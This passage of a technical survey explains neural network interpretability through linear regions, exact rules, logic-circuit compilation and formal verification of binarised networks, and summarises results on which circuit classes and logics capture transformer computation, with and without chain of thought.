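The coefficients discussed so far apply to the network's inputs. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) instead looked at how later layers divide the space of a hidden layer's activations. They proposed that groups of neighbouring regions are the network's units of meaning.

Researchers usually look for meaning in single neurons or in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But many of these respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The meaning of a direction can also change with its scale. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. Two linear regions that share a boundary usually differ in the state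 of only one neuron, so the network treats activations in them similarly and could represent similar things by placing them in nearby regions.

Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019:

- **Small groups of regions have a single meaning, even where a direction has several.** Most clusters of activations did have one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clusters based only on which neurons were on or off also worked. But a standard method for finding directions produced ones that mostly had a single meaning too, so this result gives little reason to prefer regions.
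- **Boundaries are denser between different things than between similar things.** In InceptionV1, more neurons switched per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output, and an untrained network did not show it.
- **When activations are scaled up or down, the predicted class changes where boundaries are dense.** Boundaries were dense between the original activations and zero. But the class also changed often when Black and colleagues scaled the activations up, where boundaries were sparse. They consider this prediction only partly supported.

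GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, so its regions have no sharp edges, and its attention layers multiply activations from different positions in the text. Black and colleagues leave both problems open. They are also unsure whether the gains from using regions outweigh the drawbacks.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses regions to study robustness in language models. The researchers counted how many neurons switch within a small neighbourhood of an input, and tracked this count through the training of Pythia 1.4B, a language model from 2023. As the count fell, a few activations became far larger than the rest, and the model became more resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to its embeddings, the vectors that represent the text. The digit classifier in the previous section also ended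 up with fewer boundaries near its training images.

Fahradyan and colleagues tested whether the large activations cause this by setting the six largest to zero in a smaller model, Pythia 160M. The count rose from 2,483 to 3,256, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Setting six random activations to zero changed little. But removing the largest ones also cut next-token accuracy from 41% to 21%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the model. The accompanying theory leaves out attention and normalization. The study supports the idea that region boundaries matter in language models, but it does not test whether regions have meanings.

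### Faithful or readable

The main argument for exact rules is that they match the model exactly. If LIME gives a strange explanation, either the network is strange or LIME's approximation is poor, and the user has to find out which. With an exact rule, a poor approximation can't be the cause, which helps with debugging. For example, Chu and colleagues used OpenBox to find out why a network had mistaken a bag for an ankle boot. The image matched the network's features for an ankle and a heel, but its upper left corner lacked the typical features of a bag.

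However, each rule holds only within its region. The cat classifier in the previous section had tens of thousands of regions in a single slice, so a small change to an image can change which rule applies. LIME fits one linear model to a neighbourhood that may contain many regions, so its model can be wrong at the input itself and still describe the surrounding trend better than the exact rule does.

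The features may also mean nothing to a person. A coefficient for blood pressure is informative, but a coefficient for a single pixel rarely is, and the numbers in an embedding usually have no names. The heat maps of clothing are readable partly because every garment is centred and seen from the same angle. A linear rule also doesn't directly show which features are enough to guarantee a prediction, but the logic circuits in the next section can.

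Exact rules and trees explain a network best when it is small, its inputs have names, and a few regions cover most of the data. In such cases, it may be better to train a readable model from the start, as Rudin recommends. A single linear classifier, the simplest such model, distinguished coats from pullovers with 83.9% accuracy, about three percentage points below the network.

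## How does a network become a logic circuit?

The ReLU neurons in the translations so far can output any nonnegative number. If every input is 0 or 1 and every neuron uses a step function instead of ReLU, each neuron is a logic gate and the network is a logic circuit. We can use this circuit to work out which input values are enough to guarantee a prediction.

### Neurons as gates

A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its 0-1 inputs reaches a set value, and 0 otherwise. Here is the running example with threshold gates instead of ReLUs:

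- g1 is 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, which makes it an OR gate.
- g2 is 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which makes it an AND gate.
- The output is 1 if g1 − g2 ≥ 1, so it is 1 when the OR is true and the AND is false. This is XOR.

In the ReLU version, h2 needs a weight of −2 because h1 reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1). The gate g1 never exceeds 1, so a weight of −1 is enough.

The weights don't have to be whole numbers. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

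1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

Checking all eight inputs gives the formula (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B), where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If C is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when A or B is 1, and if C is 1, it outputs 1 only when both are 1. The simpler condition A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same formula, so the formula doesn't depend on the exact weights. The output is 1 when at least two of the statements "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" are true.

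To translate a whole network, we turn each neuron into a small circuit and connect the circuits in the same way as the neurons.

### Why a plain circuit is not enough

Like the network, a circuit gives the output for one input at a time, and questions about all inputs can still be hard. Suppose we want to count the inputs for which the XOR circuit, (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ ¬(x1 ∧ x2), outputs 1. Each of its two parts, (x1 ∨ x2) and ¬(x1 ∧ x2), is true for three of the four inputs, but we can't work out from these counts alone how many inputs make both true, because the parts share variables.

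The formula (x1 ∧ ¬x2) ∨ (¬x1 ∧ x2) computes the same function and makes counting easy. We can multiply the counts for the two sides of each "and" because they use different variables, then add the counts for the two sides of the "or" because they are never true together, which gives 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. Knowledge compilation converts circuits into forms like this one, where counting takes time proportional to the size of the resulting circuit.

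A decision diagram is one such form. It tests one variable at a time, like a decision tree, but its branches can merge. An ordered binary decision diagram tests the variables in the same order on every path.

Take the neuron with inputs A, B and C. If A is 1 and B is 0, what remains of its condition is −1.05·C ≥ −0.63. If A is 0 and B is 1, it is −1.05·C ≥ −0.43. Both mean that C must be 0, so the two branches lead to the same node. The finished diagram has four nodes:

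| Node | If the variable is 1 | If the variable is 0 | Share of inputs with output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test B (first node) | Test B (second node) | 1/2 |
| B, first node | Output 1 | Test C | 3/4 |
| B, second node | Test C | Output 0 | 1/4 |
| C | Output 0 | Output 1 | 1/2 |

Each share in the last column is the average of the shares on the node's two branches, so we can fill in the column from the bottom up. The neuron outputs 1 for half of the eight inputs.

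Merging saves little here, because a full tree would have only seven nodes. It saves far more for a function that checks whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd. A tree for this function needs 2^n − 1 tests, but a diagram needs only 2n − 1.

### How large the diagrams get

Shi and colleagues give two bounds on the size of the diagram for a single neuron with n inputs. For arbitrary weights, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2). After the first i tests there are at most 2^i branches. The other n − i inputs can produce at most 2^(n−i) different sums, so at most 2^(n−i) + 1 of these branches can behave differently from one another. The smaller of these two limits is largest about halfway through the inputs, where both are about 2^(n/2). For a neuron that reads 256 pixels, 2^(n/2) is about 3 × 10^38.

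If the weights and the threshold are integers, the bound is O(nW), where W is the sum of their absolute values. This is because the remaining condition depends only on the running total, and at most about 2W totals matter. A user can round fractional weights to a fixed number of digits and scale them to integers, but each extra digit multiplies W by ten.

Shi and colleagues tested this with single neurons that take 256 pixels as input and distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one-digit weights and 98.6% with two-digit weights. With five-digit weights, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory. The diagrams are exact only for the rounded neurons.

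Neither bound covers a whole network. Shi and colleagues compile a network by combining its neurons' diagrams gate by gate, from the inputs to the output. They use sentential decision diagrams, which can branch on whole formulas and are sometimes exponentially smaller than diagrams that branch on single variables. Combining two diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s·t, so a long series of combinations can still take exponential time.

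### Three pixels that decide a digit

Shi and colleagues compiled small convolutional networks that classify 16 by 16 black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They trained each network with a smooth activation, then replaced the activation with a step function. Every neuron read at most nine inputs, so the weights did not need rounding, and each compiled circuit matched its network exactly on all 2^256 possible images. The network that distinguished 0s from 1s was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had 5,900 nodes.

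They used the circuit to find prime-implicant explanations, which are sets of input values that guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. Dropping any value from such a set removes the guarantee. For one image of a 0, the shortest explanation was three white pixels. The network classifies every image with these three white pixels as a 0, and these make up an eighth of all possible images. For an image of a 1, the shortest explanation was three patches of black pixels at the sides and two white pixels in the centre.

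These explanations make it easy to fool the network. Shi and colleagues kept the three white pixels and filled in the rest of the image to look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also made an image that looks like a 0 but that the network classifies as a 1. Up to 253 pixels can change in this kind of attack, whereas the usual attacks on classifiers change an image only slightly.

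Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned only which pixels best separate 0s from 1s in the training images, not the concepts of 0 and 1. The three pixels are good evidence for this, because the guarantee has no exceptions. But nearly all the images the guarantee covers are random noise, and real 1s must rarely contain the three white pixels, because the network is highly accurate. The explanation also doesn't show how the network combines the pixels.

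A prediction can have several such explanations. If A and B are 1 and C is 0, the three-input neuron's output has three, because any two of these values guarantee it. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, calls these explanations sufficient reasons and contrasts them with necessary reasons, which identify the smallest changes that can reverse a decision. In his example, a classifier gives a positive result for a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Diabetes and being overweight are one sufficient reason, and diabetes and the blood type are another. Removing the diabetes reverses the decision. Changing both the weight and the blood type can also reverse it, depending on the new values, but changing only one of them cannot.

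The compiled circuit also shows which pixels the network ignores. Some were at the right and bottom edges, where the filters did not reach. Others formed a block near the middle and fed into a neuron whose value never affected the output. This would be hard to discover by testing images.

### Counting over every possible image

The same method can compare networks by their average robustness. Shi and colleagues define an image's robustness as the smallest number of pixel flips that changes its class. To average this over all images, they start with every image in one class and keep only those that stay in the class whichever single pixel is flipped. The images they drop have a robustness of 1. Repeating the step on the remaining images finds those with a robustness of 2, and so on. They use the diagram to count the images at each step.

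They applied this to two networks that distinguish 1s from 2s. The networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the compiled circuit | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

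Shi and colleagues emphasize that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Averaged over all possible images, the first network was 3.3 times as robust as the second, but on real digits it was 1.7 times as robust. The average over all possible images exaggerates the practical difference because most of those images are noise.

### Networks designed for logic solvers

Binarised neural networks restrict the weights as well as the activations, so that each weight is 1 or −1, or 0 where there is no connection. Since −x equals (1 − x) − 1, a weight of −1 on x works like a weight of 1 on "not x" with a different threshold. Every neuron therefore checks whether at least k statements from a list are true, such as "at least two of A, B and not C".

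This form suits satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which look for 0-1 values that satisfy a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several statements to be true. To check robustness, the user adds clauses that limit the changes to the input and require the network to output a different class, just as with an integer program. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) introduced such an encoding, which was faster to solve than a direct integer program for the same networks. But turning "at least k of n" into clauses takes many extra variables, and a network with a few hundred neurons can produce millions of clauses.

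*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) avoided this by changing the solver to handle counting conditions directly. In the example, once two of the three statements are true, the solver sets the output to 1. If the output is already set to 1 and A to 0, it sets B to 1 and C to 0. The change made the solver more than a hundred times as fast.

They also trained networks to be easy to verify, with few connections and low thresholds. For one MNIST network, penalizing high thresholds cut the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. They compared their larger binarised networks with published results for real-valued networks of the same shape. In the table, "proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the solver proves robust:

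| Images and largest change per pixel | Binarised: seconds | Binarised: accuracy | Binarised: proved | Real-valued: seconds | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.11 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 157 | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 204 | 97.5% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.18 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 366 | 61.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 422 | 42.8% | 19.8% |

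The binarised networks took less than a thousandth of the time to verify but were less accurate, especially on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the two rows where more of the binarised network's images were proved robust, the other solver timed out on enough images to account for the difference.

Solvers can have bugs, so the solver in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) writes out a proof that a separate, formally verified program checks. The network was robust in 125 of the benchmark's 960 robustness questions. The system produced a checked proof for 124 of those 125 within the time limit, compared with 77 for the best existing alternative. While building it, the team found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed.

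In the other 835 cases a misclassified input existed, so counting such inputs is more informative. The system estimates the count by adding random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions. When m conditions leave few enough solutions to list, it multiplies their number by 2^m. With the settings in the experiments, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. The system certified the estimates for 86% of the questions, compared with 4% for the earlier method.

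### Circuits for ordinary networks

Any network that runs on a digital computer is in principle a Boolean circuit, because the computer stores every number as a fixed number of bits. Such a circuit is easy to describe but very large. For example, long multiplication of two 8-bit whole numbers takes 64 AND gates to multiply the individual bits. Adding these products takes 48 full adders of five gates each and eight half adders of two gates each, for a total of 320 gates.

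A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so its multiplications take about 320 million gates. Adding each product to a running total of up to 26 bits takes up to 130 more gates, which brings the layer to roughly 450 million. The weights are fixed after training, so the circuit can skip their zero bits, but this saves only about half the gates. Floating-point numbers need further gates to align and round the results.

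Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto (2023), in *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks*, prove that the translation works in both directions without a large increase in size. Their Boolean network logic consists of rules that update 0-1 variables all at once, in rounds. This is a program for XOR:

- a := x1 ∨ x2
- b := x1 ∧ x2
- y := a ∧ ¬b

If the inputs stay fixed, a and b have their correct values after one round, and after two rounds y is the XOR of the inputs. For a fixed number format and fixed piecewise polynomial activation functions, the size of a network's program grows in proportion to its number of neurons and connections. Conversely, a program of size s can be converted into a network whose number of neurons is proportional to s. Both results also hold for networks with loops.

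The networks built from programs can even use the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged. In real arithmetic, such a network could compute only linear functions plus constants, but floating-point rounding is not linear, and the construction uses it in place of a nonlinear activation.

A much smaller circuit is sometimes possible if its inputs are linear classifiers instead of single bits. On the unit square, f is the smaller of x1 + x2 and 2 − x1 − x2, so f is at least 0.5 exactly when

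(x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5) ∧ (x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5)

*Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (Snyder and Vishwanath, 2019) extends this to every ReLU network with two classes. It writes the network's output using only maximums and minimums of linear functions plus constants. A maximum reaches a threshold if at least one of its terms does, so it becomes an OR, and a minimum becomes an AND. The circuit gives the exact class for every real input, but not the network's exact output. Before simplification, it has a term for every combination of neuron states, so it can be very large. For one network with about 700,000 parameters and two inputs, the circuit simplified to an OR of six linear classifiers.

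Snyder and Vishwanath also used a circuit to repair a network that separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The network was 100% accurate on its training images but only 78% on test images. One part of the circuit was supposed to exclude 4s from the 5-to-9 group. It had memorized the 4s in the training data, and the network put 45% of the test 4s in the wrong group. Replacing this part with a newly trained network reduced that figure to 9% and raised overall test accuracy to 83%.

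### Truth values between 0 and 1

Łukasiewicz logic allows every truth value from 0 to 1, so it can describe a network's exact output for real-valued inputs. Its main operations are:

| Operation | Value | For truth values 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬a | 1 − a | NOT |
| a ⊕ b | min(1, a + b) | OR |
| a ⊙ b | max(0, a + b − 1) | AND |
| a ∧ b | min(a, b) | AND |

On the whole unit square, the running example equals the formula

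(x1 ⊕ x2) ∧ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2)

The term x1 ⊙ x2 equals the neuron h2. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, the formula gives min(x1 + x2, 1), which is x1 + x2. Otherwise it gives min(1, 2 − x1 − x2), which is 2 − x1 − x2. These are the two linear pieces of f. At the corners, the formula means "x1 or x2, but not both", like the version with threshold gates. At the centre it correctly gives 1.

Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that the functions with such a formula are exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions with values from 0 to 1, on inputs from 0 to 1, whose pieces all have integer coefficients and constants. A ReLU network with integer weights and biases therefore has an exact formula if its output stays between 0 and 1 for these inputs. But even the function x/2 has none, and training rarely produces integer weights.

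Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) allow fractional weights in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* by adding to the logic a constant for every rational number from 0 to 1 and multiplication by these constants. They prove that the extended logic has the same expressive power as ReLU networks with rational weights, after rescaling. Rescaling is needed because a network's values can lie outside the truth-value range of 0 to 1. They choose a bound k and replace each value x with (k + x)/(2k), which maps the interval from −k to k onto that range. The formula is therefore exact only for inputs within a chosen bound. They consider it debatable whether people find fuzzy logic easy to understand.

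The logic can also show how different networks compute the same function. C. C. Chang proved in the 1950s that a finite set of axioms is enough to turn any Łukasiewicz formula into any other that has the same value for every input. So if two networks have formulas in this logic and always give the same output, a series of algebraic steps leads from one formula to the other. Logics with different operations describe transformers.

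### Starting from the circuit

Instead of extracting a circuit from a trained network, one can learn the circuit first and build the network from it. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do this for functions with 0-1 inputs and outputs, using examples that cover only part of the truth table. Their method, MACCHIATO, repeats four steps:

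1. Find the examples that the current circuit gets wrong.
2. Pick the few inputs that most often affect whether the circuit is wrong when they flip.
3. Use a standard logic-minimization program to find a short formula in these inputs that predicts the errors.
4. Combine the formula with the current circuit by XOR, which reverses the circuit's answer wherever the formula predicts an error.

The method then replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU neurons. For a two-input XOR, this group is the running example with an extra ReLU at the output. The resulting network gives the same output as the circuit for all 0-1 inputs, and its designers know which neurons implement which gate.

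Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested MACCHIATO on random functions that depend on only some of their inputs. In one test, the function depended on 8 of its 15 inputs, and MACCHIATO could use 8 inputs at a time. With 1,000 examples, its network was 99.3% accurate, compared with 72.7% for a conventionally trained ReLU network of the same depth and width. In another test, the function again depended on 8 inputs, but MACCHIATO could use only 6 at a time. Its network reached only 91.8% accuracy even with the full truth table of about a million rows, while the conventionally trained network reached 100%.

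Knowing the circuit lets us read what the network computes, but the circuit may be wrong about cases outside the examples. Further training can also break the match between the network and the circuit. The tests used at most 23 input variables, fewer than a tenth of the number of pixels in the digit images that Shi and colleagues studied.

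## Which logic describes what transformers can compute?

A logic circuit has a fixed number of inputs, while a transformer can read texts of different lengths. To compare the two, theorists use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each input length. They treat the transformer as answering a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether its parentheses match. The set of texts that get a yes is called a language. Theorists prove which languages a given kind of transformer can recognize.

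### One circuit for every length

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), the two classes of circuit families that matter most here are AC0 and TC0. In both, the number of gates grows at most polynomially with n, and the depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output, stays constant. AC0 allows NOT gates, as well as AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates can simulate the threshold gates in the previous section.

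Parity separates the two classes. It extends XOR to n inputs and is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The XOR circuit in the previous section combined "at least 1" with "not at least 2". In the same way, "at least 3" and "not at least 4" together mean exactly 3, and an OR over all the odd counts gives parity. This circuit uses about n threshold gates, and its depth is the same for every n. No AC0 family can compute parity.

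A transformer resembles such a family because it has a fixed number of layers. A longer text adds positions that the transformer processes in parallel, without adding sequential steps.

### Why threshold gates are enough for attention

In the best-known theorem, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that softmax transformers lie in TC0 if their numbers have O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the text. Doubling the length then adds only a constant number of bits to each number. London and Kanade (2025) recount this result in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*.

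Most steps in an attention layer combine only one or two numbers, so a lookup table can compute them. Two 10-bit numbers have 2^20, or about a million, possible pairs of values. A circuit can implement this table with one AND gate to recognize each pair and OR gates to produce the bits of the answer. With O(log n) bits per number, the number of pairs is polynomial in n, so products, quotients and exponentials have circuits of constant depth and polynomial size.

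Softmax also adds n numbers, and a table for this would be far too large, so we use threshold gates instead. The sum of 1,000 ten-bit numbers, for example, is at most 1,023,000, so we can use one gate for each value k to check whether the sum is at least k. Each gate weights the bits by their place value, from 512 down to 1. As with parity, the sum is exactly k if the gate for k outputs 1 and the gate for k + 1 outputs 0. The number of gates is again polynomial.

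Each transformer layer therefore adds constant depth to the circuit, so a fixed number of layers gives a constant total depth. David Chiang later extended the theorem to numbers with polynomially many bits. The tables would then be exponentially large, so the proof needs more sophisticated threshold circuits for multiplication and division.

TC0 is also equivalent to first-order logic with two additions. First-order logic describes the positions in a text using "there is" and "for every". The additions are "for most", as in "for most positions i, the symbol at i is a", and a way to read the bits of a position's number. Every transformer covered by Chiang's theorem therefore has a sentence in this logic that is true of exactly the texts the transformer accepts.

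### Containments and equivalences

These results are containments, which go only one way. Each transformer has a matching circuit family, but some circuit families may have no matching transformer. An equivalence goes both ways. The results depend heavily on the type of attention and on rounding:

| Transformer | Logic or circuit class | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention picks one position, any position encodings | AC0 | Contained, not equal |
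| Softmax, fixed number of bits throughout | AC0 | Contained |
| Softmax, O(log n) bits | TC0, first-order logic with majority | Contained |
| Attention picks one earlier position, no position encodings | Star-free languages | Equal |
| Softmax, fixed number of bits except in attention's sums, k layers | Counting formulas of depth k | Equal |
| Softmax, O(log n) bits, polynomially many pause tokens | TC0 | Equal |

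Unique hard attention, which picks a single position, is a simplification, because practical models use softmax. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, explain why it stays within AC0 even if the numbers are unrounded. At the start, a position's vector depends only on its symbol and its position encoding (numbers that mark where the symbol stands), so an input of n symbols has about n possible vectors. Each layer combines a position's vector with one other, so the number of possibilities at most squares. For 1,000 positions and two layers, this gives about 10^12. The circuit can therefore refer to each vector by a short code and look up the scores in tables. It never has to add up n numbers, so it needs no threshold gates.

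Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin proved the equivalence with star-free languages in 2024. A star-free language is one that we can build from simpler ones by union, concatenation and complement, without unlimited repetition. Equivalently, first-order logic can define it using only the symbols and their order. "Every a has a b somewhere after it" defines a star-free language, but "the number of a's is even" does not. An attention head can compute the first-order property "there is an earlier b" by giving b the highest score, because it then picks a b whenever there is an earlier one.

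Pause tokens are meaningless symbols added to the input. London and Kanade use them to build a transformer from a circuit, with one token for each gate and each wire. Two transformer layers simulate one level of the circuit. The first copies values onto the wires, and the second adds them up at the gates. The vector size grows with the logarithm of the input length, and the weights may also change with the length, so the equivalence holds for a family of transformers, one for each length. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens but apparently could not learn it without them.

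### A logic that counts

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) gives the logic that most closely matches a softmax transformer with fixed weights. The logic can check which symbol is at the current position, count the positions so far where a formula holds, add and compare such counts, and combine statements with "and" and "not". A formula's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. The logic is equivalent to C-RASP, a small programming language.

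The theorem is that some formula of depth k defines a language if and only if some fixed-precision transformer with k layers recognizes it, once a start marker is added to every text. The transformer attends only to the current and earlier positions and has no position encodings. It rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, except the two sums in the softmax average. This exception is necessary because, if the transformer rounded everything, attention spread evenly over a long enough text would give every position a weight of zero.

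We can see why counting is enough by fixing the query, the vector that a position uses to score the others. Each score s then gives a fixed weight e^s. The average of the values v is at least c exactly when

Σ e^s · (v − c) · (number of positions with score s and value v) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all possible pairs of s and v. With fixed precision there are finitely many pairs, and we can multiply the rounded weights by a common factor to make them integers. The result is a comparison of counts, which the logic allows.

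### Matching parentheses, translated by hand

Yang and colleagues give a formula of depth 2 for correctly matched parentheses. It requires that:

- the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal at the end, and
- the number of positions at which more have closed than opened is 0.

To turn it into a transformer, we can have a head in the first layer pay equal attention to all positions so far, with the value 1 for an opening parenthesis, −1 for a closing one and 0 for the start marker. The average of these values is negative exactly when there are more closing than opening parentheses so far. In a long text, the average can be too close to zero to represent, but if the transformer rounds down, every negative average stays negative. Two ReLU neurons can then compute a flag that is 1 if the average is negative and 0 otherwise. If the smallest step in the number format is 2^(−p) and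 t is −2^p times the rounded average, the flag is ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1).

Take the text "())(", which has two parentheses of each kind in the wrong order:

| Symbol | Opened | Closed | Average | Flag | Flags so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ) | 1 | 2 | −1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| ( | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A head in the second layer gives each flag the value −1 and takes the average, which is −1/5 at the end of the text. The average is negative, so there was a flag somewhere and the transformer rejects the text. A second head in the first layer, with the opposite signs, checks for too many opening parentheses. The formula nests one count inside another, and the transformer needs one layer for each count.

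### Depth in theory and in training

The equivalence makes it possible to prove that some tasks need more layers. Let L_k be the set of texts made of k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, "aabbba" is in L_3. Yang and colleagues prove that recognizing L_k requires at least k layers, and that k layers are enough.

A formula of depth 1 compares only totals, so its result doesn't depend on the order of the symbols before the last one. For deeper formulas, we can draw a text as a path on a grid, one step right for each a and one step up for each b. An innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", divides the grid along a straight line. A large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of these lines cross. Inside the rectangle, the results of these comparisons never change, so we can replace them with constants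 and remove one level of nesting. Repeating this leaves a formula of depth 1, but it still has to distinguish "ab" from "ba" in the middle of the text, which a formula of depth 1 cannot do.

The researchers then trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers on texts of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on texts of up to 400. At each position the model had to predict which symbols could come next, and a text counted as correct only if every prediction was right. This task is slightly easier than recognition, because the model sees only valid texts. In theory, k layers are enough for L_(k+2) but not for L_(k+3). These are some of the results:

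| Language | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| L_6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| L_8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| L_10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| L_12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The theory predicts well where accuracy approaches 100%, except for L_12. A formula of the right depth exists for L_12 too, but training did not produce a network that did the task reliably. The 77% accuracy for L_10 is also consistent with the theory, which only rules out a network that is right for every text of every length.

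The transformers in the experiments had no position encodings. A version of the theorem covers several common encodings, with a different set of languages, but Yang and colleagues expect its limits to appear only on extremely long inputs. It is therefore unclear how far the results of the block experiments apply to language models, which normally use such encodings.

### What changes with chain of thought

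A model that writes intermediate steps before answering uses a chain of thought. It feeds each token it writes back into its input, so every token adds another pass through all the layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta list how the number of steps changes what transformers with O(log n)-bit numbers can do:

- With O(log n) steps, softmax transformers still recognize only languages in TC0.
- With polynomially many steps, transformers that average over all the highest-scoring positions recognize exactly the languages in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
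- With no limit on the steps, softmax transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer can't store the tape, but it can write down every move the machine makes. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

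He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how much the content of the chain of thought matters. The main task was to multiply n elements of A5, a group of 60 permutations. Small four-layer transformers trained to write down each running product were always right for up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from random guessing. Without a chain, accuracy collapsed at 16 elements for two-layer models and at 64 for four-layer models, while eight-layer models still reached 89% at 64.

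Larger models behaved similarly, but the reason is less clear. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, was right 62% of the time for four elements of A5 with its full chain, and no Qwen3 model tested exceeded 3% without one. Without a chain, the models did equally badly on two other groups for which constant-depth threshold circuits are known to exist, so a limit on constant-depth circuits cannot explain those failures. It also cannot explain a failure on four elements of A5, because a table with 60^4 (about 13 million) rows would solve that problem in one step.

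### Is TC0 really smaller?

He et al. treat guessing as the best that any TC0 circuit can do on long products in A5. This depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of polynomial-size circuit families with gates of at most two inputs and depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains TC0 and, as Lin and Barcelo note, every regular language, including the yes-or-no form of the A5 task. If the two classes were equal, a constant-depth threshold circuit could solve the task perfectly. The correct claim is that transformers without a chain cannot solve it for all lengths if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

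Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that TC0 might even equal P. A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would rule this out, because NC1 lies inside P. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results that an unreleased AI model had produced by October 7, contains no such proof, though it includes a paper on depth-three circuits and a proof that parity is not in a quantum relative of AC0.

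In November, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not give a way to separate the traditional classes. Algebraic circuits only add and multiply, and may be much weaker than Boolean circuits.

The question appears to be still open, but it may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a new lower bound for matrix multiplication that he had expected to be almost as hard to prove as P ≠ NP, and he now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. But Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to see one in his lifetime. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

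Some limits need no such assumption. AC0 cannot compute parity, and the depth results for L_k are also unconditional. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu also proved unconditionally, as Yang and colleagues describe, that a transformer with k layers needs impractically wide layers to apply k + 1 functions in sequence, but that a modest width is enough with one more layer.

### From a class of models to one model

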